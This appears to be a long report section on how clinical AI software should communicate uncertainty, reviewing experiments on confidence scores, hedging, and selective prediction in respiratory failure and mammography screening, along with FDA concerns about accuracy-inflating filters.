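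### Doubts about intervals around individual risks

Gerds and Kattan argue in their 2021 textbook *Medical Risk Prediction Models* that confidence intervals around predicted probabilities are of limited use, mainly because they are hard to interpret. One likely mistake is to read the interval as a range of possible outcomes for the patient. A patient either has sepsis or does not, so a 95% interval for the outcome would have to include both possibilities whenever the risk is between 5% and 95%.

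Riley and colleagues argue that intervals also help the people who choose and appraise models, and can show which patient groups the data represent poorly. None of these uses requires a doctor to interpret an interval during a consultation. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether to show intervals on the doctor's screen, and both sides could accept them in the labelling.

A more technical objection is that the usual interval leaves out most of the uncertainty. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was cancerous for 100 patients in Leuven, Belgium. They combined 33 ways of building a model, 6 ways of handling the data and 3 source hospitals to get 594 approaches. They trained each approach on 100 random samples, which produced 59,400 models. They did this with samples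 of 400, 2,000 and 10,000 patients, using synthetic data based on real records.

When only the sample of 10,000 patients varied, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 4 percentage points on average, compared with 39 points when the approach varied too. The usual kind of interval, which reflects only sampling variation, would have been about a tenth as wide as the full spread. At a 10% risk threshold for recommending surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about a patient when both the sample and the approach varied, compared with 1% when only the sample varied. The spread depends on which approaches the researchers included, and some of it comes from applying models from Rome and Malmö to patients in Leuven. But the researchers did not vary the six predictors, and they think they probably underestimated the uncertainty.

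They also argue that a patient has no single true risk, so no interval can show how close the software's estimate is to it. A risk always belongs to a group of patients who share certain characteristics, and every patient belongs to many such groups. A 54-year-old smoker, for example, has one risk as a 54-year-old and another as a smoker. The reply is that a doctor can still ask a narrower question, such as how much the estimate might change if the lactate result arrived, and software could answer that.

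The models Barreñada and colleagues studied had high average discrimination, with an area under the curve of 0.92 to 0.93. The researchers argue that a model can still be worth using if it improves decisions across a population, even when another equally useful model would lead to different treatment for some patients. They want doctors to take the uncertainty into account when discussing treatment with patients. A plain statement that other good models might give a quite different risk would be more accurate than a narrow interval, although doctors could not use it in a calculation.

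### Whether disclosure shifts responsibility to the clinician

Another objection is that disclosure moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the clinician. The manufacturer can fault a doctor for following a sepsis score marked "low confidence" that leads to a bad result, or for ignoring one that was right. A company might also find it safer to show wide intervals for everyone than to improve the model.

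Doctors are already responsible for these decisions, and without disclosure they make them with less information. Whether it is fair for disclosure to shift more of the blame onto them depends largely on whether they can act on the warning. How courts would divide the blame is a separate matter. A doctor who sees "Low confidence because lactate is missing" can order the test, but one who sees only "Low confidence" in the middle of the night, with no further test available, has the same decision to make and will bear more of the blame for it.

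A regulator could limit the shift by requiring manufacturers to fix avoidable errors before warning about them, as European device rules already do, and to state the cause of the uncertainty when they know it. It could also check whether the uncertainty estimates distinguish reliable outputs from unreliable ones, so that companies can't protect themselves by giving the same warning for every patient.

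## Experiments that showed clinicians a confidence figure

Clinicians may not use a confidence figure, such as "62% confident", the way decision theory recommends, so researchers have run experiments to see how they do use it. The figures sometimes changed how much clinicians trusted the software and how often they agreed with it. There is little evidence that the figures helped clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones, partly because few experiments compared the same output with and without a figure.

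### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

These experiments measure different outcomes that are easy to confuse. Trust is usually measured with a questionnaire on how much clinicians trust the software. Overall reliance is how often they accept its outputs. Appropriate reliance is how well they accept correct outputs and reject incorrect ones.

Suppose software is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor accepts every output. After the manufacturer adds a confidence score, the doctor rejects 10 outputs. If 8 of those were right and 2 were wrong, the doctor has only become more sceptical in general, because 80% of all the outputs were right. If 2 were right and 8 were wrong, the score has helped. The doctor accepts 90 outputs in both cases, and might report the same level of trust.

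Trust can also change without a matching change in behaviour. In *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust*, Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2024) asked 20 Dutch radiologists to assess seven chest scans for lung nodules, first alone and then with software. Half of them also saw the features of each nodule, such as its size and margins, to explain the software's classification. Trust fell significantly in that half, but the two halves did not differ significantly in how often they changed their assessments. Everyone saw the software's confidence, so the study could not measure the effect of showing it.

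### How often physicians resist wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem that a confidence figure would have to solve. In the study, 46 physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease. After each answer, they saw the answer from CORA, a system that searches guidelines and a textbook before a language model replies. They also saw the passages that CORA cited, judged whether those passages supported its answer, and could then change their original choice.

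Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Among the 171 decisions in which the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, physicians switched to CORA's answer 64.3% of the time. Among the 48 in which the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, physicians kept their own answer 64.6% of the time (95% interval 51% to 78%).

CORA did not display a confidence score, but its citations may have worked as an informal sign of confidence. Physicians kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 decisions when they thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought that none did. The researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, so this pattern does not prove that the citations caused physicians to change their answers. It does suggest that a high confidence score beside a wrong answer could persuade physicians in the same way.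 The study also had no group that reconsidered the questions without CORA, so some of the gain in accuracy may have come from a second look.

Other clinicians have relied on advice too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists adopted correct advice in only 10% of the 1,384 cases where they had been wrong. They kept their own correct answer in 86% of the 569 cases where the advice was wrong. A display that made these dermatologists more sceptical would have had little over-reliance to reduce, and could have led them to reject some of the few corrections they did accept.

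In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, radiologists looked for lung cancer on chest X-rays. Their false negative rate was 2.7% without AI, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. Results differ so much between studies that a regulator cannot assume clinicians generally trust software too much or too little.

### Confidence scores for breast ultrasound

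*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) compared software that displayed a confidence score with the same software without one. The 28 participants, about 60% of them radiologists, worked in the United States. They classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, ten images at a time. They first worked alone, then saw the software's diagnosis, and in the next stage also saw its probability for each of the three diagnoses. Two later stages added first the suspected location of the tumour and then areas of high and low confidence within the image. The software was right about 81% of the time.

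The researchers counted a score as low if the software's highest probability was under 90%. The table compares images with low and high scores to images from the stage that showed only a diagnosis. A difference is usually considered statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Outcome | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, on a five-point scale | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
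| Agreement with the software, on a five-point scale | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
| Correct diagnoses | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |
| Time per image | +50% (p = 0.009) | −5% (p = 0.818) |

Low confidence scores made clinicians trust the software less, agree with it less and take longer. High scores had no significant effect on trust, although Rezaeian and colleagues state in their abstract that these scores increased it substantially. The researchers did not separate agreement with right diagnoses from agreement with wrong ones, so the lower agreement could reflect better judgement or general caution.

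They conclude that high scores led to over-reliance and reduced accuracy. The accuracy figures are hard to reconcile with this, because accuracy fell more with low scores than with high scores, yet the larger fall is reported as far from significant and the smaller one as significant. If both p-values were correct, the estimate for low scores would have to be about 30 times less precise than the estimate for high scores, even though both come from the same clinicians in the same stages. Swapping the p-values would make the estimates almost equally precise, so a misprint is likely. In that case, accuracy fell significantly on images with low scores, which were probably harder, and high scores had no detectable effect on accuracy.

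Every clinician also went through the stages in the same order, so practice or tiredness, rather than the scores, could explain some of the differences between stages. Clinicians reported significantly more stress in the stage that added the tumour's location, but not in the one that added only the probabilities.

### Probabilities for chest X-rays

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on clinicians. The researchers recruited 227 radiologists through companies that read scans remotely and showed them chest X-rays with or without an AI's probabilities for various conditions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. They judged the radiologists' assessments against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

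The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its probabilities did not improve their performance on average, even though they moved their own estimates towards its figures. Their assessments improved when the AI was highly confident but got worse when it was uncertain. The AI also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own assessment, but made those who were confident perform worse.

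Radiologists did worse with the AI than without it when its probability was near 50%. This counts against the simple argument that disclosing uncertainty lets clinicians fall back on their own judgement when the AI is unsure. Radiologists who did that would have done about as well as without the AI. However, the experiment compared showing a probability with showing no AI output at all. A plain label of "pneumonia" might have misled the radiologists even more than a probability of 55%, but the experiment did not test this.

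Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's probabilities too little weight, and they treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. To see why the second error matters, suppose that 20% of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the probability of pneumonia at 60%. The AI also gives 60%, but only because it detected the same shadow, so the probability is still 60%. If the two had relied on independent evidence, the combined probability would have been 90%. A radiologist who wrongly assumed independence would count the shadow twice and could treat the patient because of the inflated probability.

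In the researchers' theoretical analysis, giving the AI too little weight only reduces its benefit, while double counting can make the radiologist worse off than with no AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about double counting. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score does not solve this problem, because it does not show the radiologist what evidence the AI used. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

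Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the data on all 227 radiologists and measured how often their yes-or-no judgements matched those of the specialists. Accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar ability, those whose confidence in their own judgements was closer to their actual accuracy also tended to gain more. This makes sense, because a doctor who disagrees with the software has to compare its confidence with their own. But the link between well-matched confidence and gains was weaker and no longer significant when radiologists had the clinical history, as they usually do in practice.

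### Numbers, labels, intervals and words

Differences in format explain some of the mixed results. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared three displays for the same kind of software: a probability for each possible diagnosis, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, and similar images with known diagnoses. The list of probabilities worked better than the similar images when people used the software on a mobile device. This shows that displaying probabilities can be useful, but the list also told people which alternatives to consider, so the improvement could have come from the names of the diagnoses as well as the numbers.

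Later studies of skin cancer diagnosis used different formats. *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, a review, lists some that displayed the top three diagnoses and others that displayed a probability from 0 to 100%. This variation makes it difficult to combine their results into a single estimate of the effect of showing a confidence figure.

Verbal labels are quicker to read than numbers but can hide what the software is confident about. In the lung nodule study, Ewals and colleagues showed each classification with a percentage and an icon for low, medium or high confidence. The icon was "high" for a malignant classification with a 38% chance of being right, and "low" for a benign classification with a 94% chance. The labels made sense within each type of classification, and a 38% chance of cancer is worth investigating. But a radiologist who looked only at the icons would have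 thought the malignant classification was more likely to be right than the benign one.

Intervals can be even harder to read. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested forecasts of how many nurses a ward would need. Their 16 participants were hospital staff, mostly ward managers who planned shifts. The software showed the forecast as a line and the 95% prediction interval as a shaded band, and participants could open a short explanation of the band. They were good at finding the days when they needed to change the plan. But when they were asked which days had the most uncertain forecasts of staff absences, on average only a quarter of the days they named were right.

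Participants' average confidence in their own decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.00 without the band and 3.94 with it. When the software also showed how well its past forecasts had matched events, average confidence was 4.44, which did not differ significantly from either of the other scores. The band did not significantly change how well participants read the forecasts themselves. The participants were scheduling nurses rather than making decisions about patients, and the researchers drew the intervals by hand to suit the tasks. Even so, a doctor with a sepsis score would have less time than these planners to work out what an interval meant.

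Clinicians might find a frequency easier, such as "of 100 patients like this one, the software is wrong about 15". The evidence comes from lay people. Rollwagen and colleagues describe an experiment on skin cancer screening in which Cao and colleagues presented the software's uncertainty this way. Participants relied on the software more appropriately and were less inclined to favour whatever confirmed their first opinion. Their age and familiarity with statistics also affected how well they did with the software. Doctors have more training than the participants but may also have firmer first opinions, so the benefit could be larger or smaller for them.

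Software that answers in sentences can most naturally express uncertainty by hedging, and the exact words seem to matter. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective. A rule that only required software to "express uncertainty" would allow either wording.

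Developers also have to choose where to mark uncertainty in a long answer. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 lay people eight difficult medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw no uncertainty information. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the most uncertain words.

Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often. The other two displays did not, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. People who saw a score for each step also checked other sources, such as the internet, less, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. In a hospital, this could be a serious side effect, since one purpose of a warning is to make the doctor look at the patient's record again.

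Replacing numbers with words would not necessarily lead people to weigh the software's output correctly. Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists precise probabilities, while participants in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) received qualitative recommendations. In both experiments, people gave the AI too little weight.

The best format may also depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave lay people visual puzzles and logic questions, with help from software that was right 60% of the time. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the software's probability for each option got 60.5% right, which was not significantly better than people who saw only its answer. On the logic questions, they got 47.0% right, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer and 72.5% for those who saw a language model's explanation.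 They still rated their trust in the probabilities at 4.0 out of 5 on the logic questions, so a manufacturer that tested the display by asking users whether they trusted it could have judged it a success.

### Whether the figure points to the right cases

A confidence figure can help clinicians find errors only if it is lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. In the user study by Wang and colleagues, five medical experts looked at images of blood cells, each with the software's classification and an uncertainty score. They saw three right classifications with low uncertainty, three wrong ones with high uncertainty and three wrong ones with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the software in 12 of their 30 responses to the wrong classifications.

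Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that uncertainty scores are not enough to prevent over-reliance, but the result supports a narrower conclusion. The uncertainty score was low for half of the wrong classifications, so an expert who agreed with the software on those may have used the score as intended. There was also no comparison without scores, so we can't tell whether seeing them made experts more or less likely to agree with wrong classifications. With only 30 responses, the 95% interval around 40% would run from about 25% to 58% even if the responses were independent.

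The experts then saw which parts of each image had contributed to the uncertainty. This tended to raise their confidence in correct classifications and lower it in wrong ones that had high uncertainty scores. For wrong classifications with low scores, the effect was mixed, and in four responses the expert became more confident. Explaining the uncertainty may therefore help when the score is sound, but it did not reliably counter the effect of a misleading score.

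An experiment outside medicine separated the effect of expressing doubt from the quality of the estimate behind it. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 210 lay people to judge an AI's moves in a puzzle they could not fully see. With the AI's ordinary messages, people accepted 78% of its wrong moves. When the researchers added precise descriptions of the pieces, and expressions of doubt on moves they knew to be wrong, people accepted 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

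No real product can place hedges according to which outputs are wrong, because its developers do not know that in advance. When the researchers instead placed the hedges according to the AI's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at detecting errors, people deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. For a regulator, evidence about one product's display therefore does not apply to another product whose scores are worse at detecting errors, even if the two screens look identical.

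### Whether clinicians and software fail on the same cases

An accurate warning is of limited use if the clinician finds the same cases difficult. Poelitz and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people accepted recommendations more often when the confidence score was high. Their decisions did not improve, however, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence score was low.

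Suppose software marks 20 of 100 outputs as "low confidence", and 12 of those 20 are right. A doctor who relies on their own judgement for those 20 patients gains 4 right answers if they would get 16 right alone, but loses 2 if they would get only 10 right. The same response to the same score can therefore help or harm, depending on how accurate the doctor is on the marked cases. A gain is likely when the software fails for a reason that does not affect people, as with the mirrored organs that Kompa and colleagues describe. It is less likely when a blurred scan or an early stage of disease makes the diagnosis harder for everyone. Manufacturers could find out whether to expect a gain by measuring how accurate unaided clinicians are on the cases that the software marks as uncertain.

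### Experience and time pressure

Less experienced clinicians may need more protection from wrong advice. In *Do as AI say*, physicians often failed to dismiss inaccurate diagnostic advice, whether they thought it came from an AI or a person. Those with less expertise in the task were especially likely to agree with it. But Tschandl and colleagues found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level of experience, including experts.

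Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, watched 16 kidney specialists and obstetricians use software that showed how a patient's risk had changed over time and which factors had contributed. Senior clinicians explored the data more and used it to challenge the software, while junior clinicians used the software more as a guide to organising their own analysis. Overall, clinicians became more confident in their decisions and found the work less demanding, but their accuracy was about the same as without the software. In the nurse scheduling study, shift planners became less confident, also without a clear change in performance. Clinicians' confidence is therefore a poor measure of whether the display helped.

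The effect of time pressure is largely unknown. In the breast ultrasound study, clinicians spent about 50% longer on images with low scores, although those images may have been harder. The extra time could be worthwhile in a clinic but harmful in an emergency department. Rezaeian and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not include high-pressure decisions, and the radiologists in the lung nodule study worked in a separate, quiet room. FDA worries most about automation bias in urgent decisions, but these results come from calmer conditions.

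### What these designs cannot show

Most of these studies used written cases or old images, so they measured participants' responses rather than whether patients survived or were treated in time. Participants knew that researchers were watching them, and their choices could not harm anyone. Some of the studies also included far more errors than a good product would make. Wang and colleagues showed participants nine classifications, six of which were wrong, and half of the answers shown in the study by Villavicencio and colleagues were wrong. Errors that frequent may keep people alert, whereas a doctor whose software has been right 50 times in a row may not look at the confidence score the next time.

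The samples are also too small to measure how often physicians resist wrong advice, which is the outcome that matters most. Suppose a confidence score raised that rate from 65% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a study would need about 325 decisions per group where the physician was right at first and the software was wrong. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, only 48 of 736 decisions were of this kind. At that rate, each group would need about 5,000 decisions in total, or more than 300 physicians answering 16 questions each. The real number would be higher, because this calculation treats a physician's decisions as independent, which they are not. A study with 5 or 28 clinicians could miss an improvement of this size.

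Short experiments cannot show what happens when clinicians get used to a display. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) followed radiologists who used software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in ordinary practice. Disagreement with the software fell sharply at first and then levelled off, and radiologists still differed greatly from one another after years of use. The fall could mean that they had learned when the software was right, or that they had stopped checking it. Clinicians could likewise learn to use a confidence figure better with practice, or stop noticing it.

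None of these experiments tests a legal mandate. Researchers choose one display and give it to volunteers, whereas a mandate would produce many displays of varying quality, and clinicians would see several in a day. If a regulator introduced a requirement in some hospitals before others, researchers could compare how often clinicians in the two groups followed right and wrong outputs. Busch and colleagues made a similar comparison between American states with and without breast density notices.

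## Software that withholds uncertain outputs

In the experiments on confidence figures, clinicians often failed to use the figure to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Selective prediction does not depend on that skill, because the software itself withholds its most uncertain outputs. Researchers have mostly tested it in simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no output decides just as they would if the hospital had no such software. This assumption did not fully hold when researchers tested it with 259 clinicians.

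### Setting the limit

Before the software is used, its developers choose a limit for the uncertainty, usually by trying several limits on patients whose diagnoses they know. For each new patient, the software makes a prediction and estimates how uncertain it is. The software shows the prediction only if the uncertainty is below the limit. Otherwise, it shows a message, and the patient gets ordinary care, such as a doctor's own diagnosis or a reading by two radiologists.

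Suppose a program labels 1,000 test scans "tumour" or "no tumour", and its developers rank the scans by estimated uncertainty. The program is right about 490 of the 500 least uncertain scans, 270 of the next 300 and 140 of the 200 most uncertain. Doctors working alone would be right about 255 of those 300 and 150 of those 200. The table compares three limits on uncertainty above which the program withholds its output, assuming that doctors accept every output they see.

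| Outputs shown | Accuracy of those outputs | Wrong outputs shown | Right outputs withheld | Right decisions in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 800 | 95% | 40 | 140 | 910 |
| 500 | 98% | 10 | 410 | 895 |

A stricter limit makes the displayed outputs more accurate but leaves more cases to doctors. (Researchers call the share of cases that get an output "coverage", which is different from the coverage of a conformal prediction set.) The best limit here withholds only the last 200 outputs, because doctors do better than the program on those scans, although 140 of those outputs were right. If the uncertainty estimate had been unrelated to the errors, withholding 200 outputs would have left doctors without help on a fifth of the scans, and the accuracy of the rest would have stayed at 90%.

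Withholding works better for labels like these than for risk scores. A risk score's uncertainty interval may be wide but still lie entirely above the treatment threshold, in which case withholding the score would hide a useful warning.

### The respiratory failure experiment

For *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited clinicians in nine US states who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient may have any combination of them, and each has its own treatment. The clinicians worked online through nine cases based on real patients, each with a history, test results and a chest X-ray.

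All the clinicians did the first three cases without AI. For the other six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the AI's predictions, a score from 0 to 100 for each of the three causes. For the other 134, the researchers withheld some of these scores and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. A clinician in this group could therefore see a score for heart failure but not for pneumonia in the same patient.

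The researchers chose which predictions to withhold using the patients' known diagnoses, not by estimating uncertainty. They withheld 28 of the 135 predictions, and about one in ten of those 28 was right. No real product could select its errors so well, and in the example above 70% of the withheld outputs were right. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians react to a missing output when that output would usually have been wrong. The table gives the results for the 28 withheld predictions.

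| Outcome | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatment missed (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| False positive diagnoses | 28% | 44% | 21% |
| False negative diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |

When clinicians saw the mostly wrong predictions, they did significantly worse on all three treatment measures than without AI. When the software withheld those predictions, unneeded treatment returned to its level without AI, but clinicians still missed needed treatments significantly more often than without AI. Overall treatment accuracy recovered only partly, to 7 points below its level without AI, a difference that was not statistically significant.

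The paper's full title includes the claim that selective prediction "increases false negatives", which is true only in comparison with having no AI. Clinicians missed needed treatments about equally often whether they saw the wrong predictions or a message instead. For a hospital that will use the software anyway, withholding these predictions would have prevented many unneeded treatments and hardly changed how many needed treatments were missed.

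The value of withholding wrong predictions depends on how much harm each type of error does. Suppose 50 of 100 such decisions concern patients who need the treatment, and a missed treatment does 9 units of harm and an unneeded one does 1, as in the earlier sepsis example. The errors would do about 160 units of harm without AI, 212 if the software showed its wrong predictions and 210 if it withheld them. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in respiratory failure.

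The evidence for the rise in false negatives is not conclusive. The researchers had preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and on that measure withholding restored performance almost completely. The rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not statistically significant. But false negatives rose for both diagnoses and treatments, so a manufacturer could not safely assume the effect was due to chance.

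Clinicians still used the predictions they were shown when the software withheld others. Both AI groups saw 107 of the same predictions, 91% of which were accurate. For those cases, treatment accuracy was 76% without AI, 81% in the group that saw every prediction, and 83% in the group for which the software withheld uncertain ones.

Selective prediction seemed to have less effect on clinicians who had used decision support tools before. Among the 181 who had never used one in practice, the rate of missed treatments rose from 30% without AI to 43% with selective prediction. Among the 78 who had, it rose only from 35% to 37%, and their overall accuracy returned to its original 61%. This could mean that the effect fades as clinicians learn what such tools can't do. However, the researchers did not test the difference for significance, and the clinicians who had used the tools were also older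 and more likely to be physicians, rather than nurse practitioners or physician assistants.

### Why silence can reassure

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken the missing score as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, or that the displayed scores may have drawn their attention. A doctor who sees a high score for heart failure may treat that and think less about pneumonia, which has no score. In an earlier wildlife conservation experiment, Bondi and colleagues found that withholding did reduce the harm from wrong predictions, but their AI showed either all its predictions or none.

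The results do not clearly favour either explanation. If clinicians had simply read the message as "no disease", they should also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI, and they did not. Their diagnoses fit that reading better, with fewer false positives and more false negatives than without AI, but neither difference was significant. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the software withheld a prediction, which suggests that at least some of them took the message as a sign of difficulty.

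Explaining the message beforehand did not prevent the effect. Clinicians in the selective prediction group had to choose the correct explanation, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition", before they could continue. A manufacturer that put the same sentence in its instructions could not expect a better result. The researchers suggest that more training might help, but hospital staff change often.

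The message could give more information than "the model defers to you". For a patient with an unclear X-ray, it might read, "No estimate for pneumonia because the X-ray is unclear. Pneumonia is still possible." This explains the missing estimate and corrects the likely misreading that pneumonia has been ruled out, while the clinician is making the decision. The message could also suggest a next step, since American breast density notices had a detectable effect only where they had to mention further screening. Nobody has shown that such wording would reduce missed treatments, so a manufacturer would have to test it.

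Software that raises alarms needs to give some message when it withholds an output. If a sepsis alarm stays silent both for low-risk patients and for patients it cannot assess, a nurse cannot tell the two groups apart and will probably assume that both are low risk.

### Labelling only the clear scans

Selective prediction is already used in breast screening. In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram. If either finds it suspicious, a conference decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

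The software, Vara MG, labelled only the scans it rated least or most suspicious. It tagged 57% of scans "normal" before the radiologist read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had judged the scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area and prompted a second look. The other 42% of scans got no label.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the two readers used the software, and 5.7 when neither did, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, which was not a significant difference. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts they saw, and this led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged "normal". They spent an average of 39 seconds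 on a tagged scan and 67 seconds on an untagged one.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the scans tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% fewer scans to read and would have recalled 32.6 women per 1,000. The detection rate would still have been about 6.7, although the 20 cancers would have gone undetected at that screening.

PRAIM shows that a programme can use such software without finding fewer cancers. It does not show how much of the gain came from withholding, because no radiologist used a version that labelled every scan. The 204 cancers came from outputs that the software showed. Radiologists also chose for each scan whether to use the software, and some read the "normal" scans with it and then switched to their usual program for the rest. The researchers adjusted for this, but radiologists read many of the unlabelled scans outside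 the software, which makes it hard to study how the missing label affected their readings.

In this design, a missing label should not reassure anyone. Among women in the software group, radiologists found cancer in about 1 in 64 whose scans lacked the "normal" tag, compared with 1 in 7,700 whose scans had it. A radiologist who knew this would look harder at an untagged scan. What a withheld output means to a clinician therefore depends on what the software reports for other patients, and a lesson from the respiratory failure experiment may not apply to a screening programme.

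### Leaving uncertain scans to two radiologists

A Dutch design goes further and lets the AI decide alone when its uncertainty is low. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes the study by Verboom and colleagues. They used 41,469 mammograms taken in Utrecht between 2003 and 2018, which two radiologists had already read. Their AI gave each scan a score for the probability of cancer and a separate estimate of uncertainty. Scans with high uncertainty went to two radiologists whatever the score, and for the rest the score alone determined whether to recall the woman. The researchers set the thresholds for score and uncertainty on half of the data and tested them on the other half.

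*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* also summarises two other ways the researchers tried using the same AI. One left every decision to the AI, and the other sent the scans with the highest scores to radiologists, regardless of the uncertainty estimate.

| Who decides | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Scans that radiologists read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 6.7 | 23.9 | 100% |
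| AI alone | Similar | 52.8 | 0% |
| Radiologists for the highest scores, AI for the rest | Similar | Similar | 91.1% |
| Radiologists for uncertain scans, AI for the rest | 6.6 | 23.7 | 61.9% |

Unlike PRAIM, these comparisons can isolate the effect of the uncertainty estimate. With the same AI and scans, and similar results for patients, using the estimate reduced the radiologists' share from 91.1% to 61.9%. The estimate also identified the scans on which the AI was weaker: the AI's area under the curve was 0.96 for scans with low uncertainty and 0.87 for the others. A simple measure calculated from the AI's probabilities worked at least as well as more elaborate ones.

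In the test half, the AI would have confidently dismissed one cancer that screening had found, an early cancer confined to the milk ducts in a 52-year-old woman. The first of her two radiologists had also missed it. The AI would have made about 19% of the recalls without any radiologist seeing the scan. Verboom noted that most women prefer at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggested that radiologists could also review the AI's recalls.

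The study was a simulation on old scans, so it assumed that radiologists would read the uncertain scans as they had read them years before. That assumption failed in the respiratory failure experiment. Radiologists who knew that the AI was uncertain about every scan on their list might become more careful, or recall more women. The data also came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), the researchers plan a prospective screening study of 84,000 women. In an interview with AJMC (2025), a researcher on the study said that the figures would differ in countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each scan.

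Results from real use may be more mixed than simulated ones. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on a prospective study in which radiologists did not read the scans that AI had classified as low risk, about two thirds of the total. The radiologists found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women. The system sorted scans by risk, not uncertainty, so its results are weak evidence about withholding, but they show that removing scans from the radiologists' list can leave recalls higher than a simulation would suggest.

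### Filters that flatter a device

Withholding can also make a product look more accurate than it is. In an appendix to its 2025 draft guidance, FDA warns about algorithms that discard "low-quality" cases before the AI analyses them. Some of those cases may be good images of patients who are hard to diagnose. Discarding such images leaves more patients than necessary without a result, and if the manufacturer also leaves them out of its accuracy figures, the figures will be too high.

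FDA gives the example of two phone apps that use the same AI model to detect a skin disease, except that app A rejects more photographs than app B. App A will probably appear more accurate. To put numbers on this, suppose each app receives the same 1,000 photographs. App A rejects 200 and correctly classifies 760 of the other 800, or 95%. App B rejects 20 and correctly classifies 882 of the other 980, or 90%. A hospital that compared only these percentages would choose app A, although app B gives 122 more patients a correct answer.

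The FDA suggests that manufacturers check what proportion of cases the filter rejects, then recalculate accuracy as if the AI had got every rejected case wrong. App A's accuracy falls to 76% and app B's to 88%, which reverses their ranking. If a filter rejects very few cases, the two calculations give nearly the same result and the regulator has little reason for concern.

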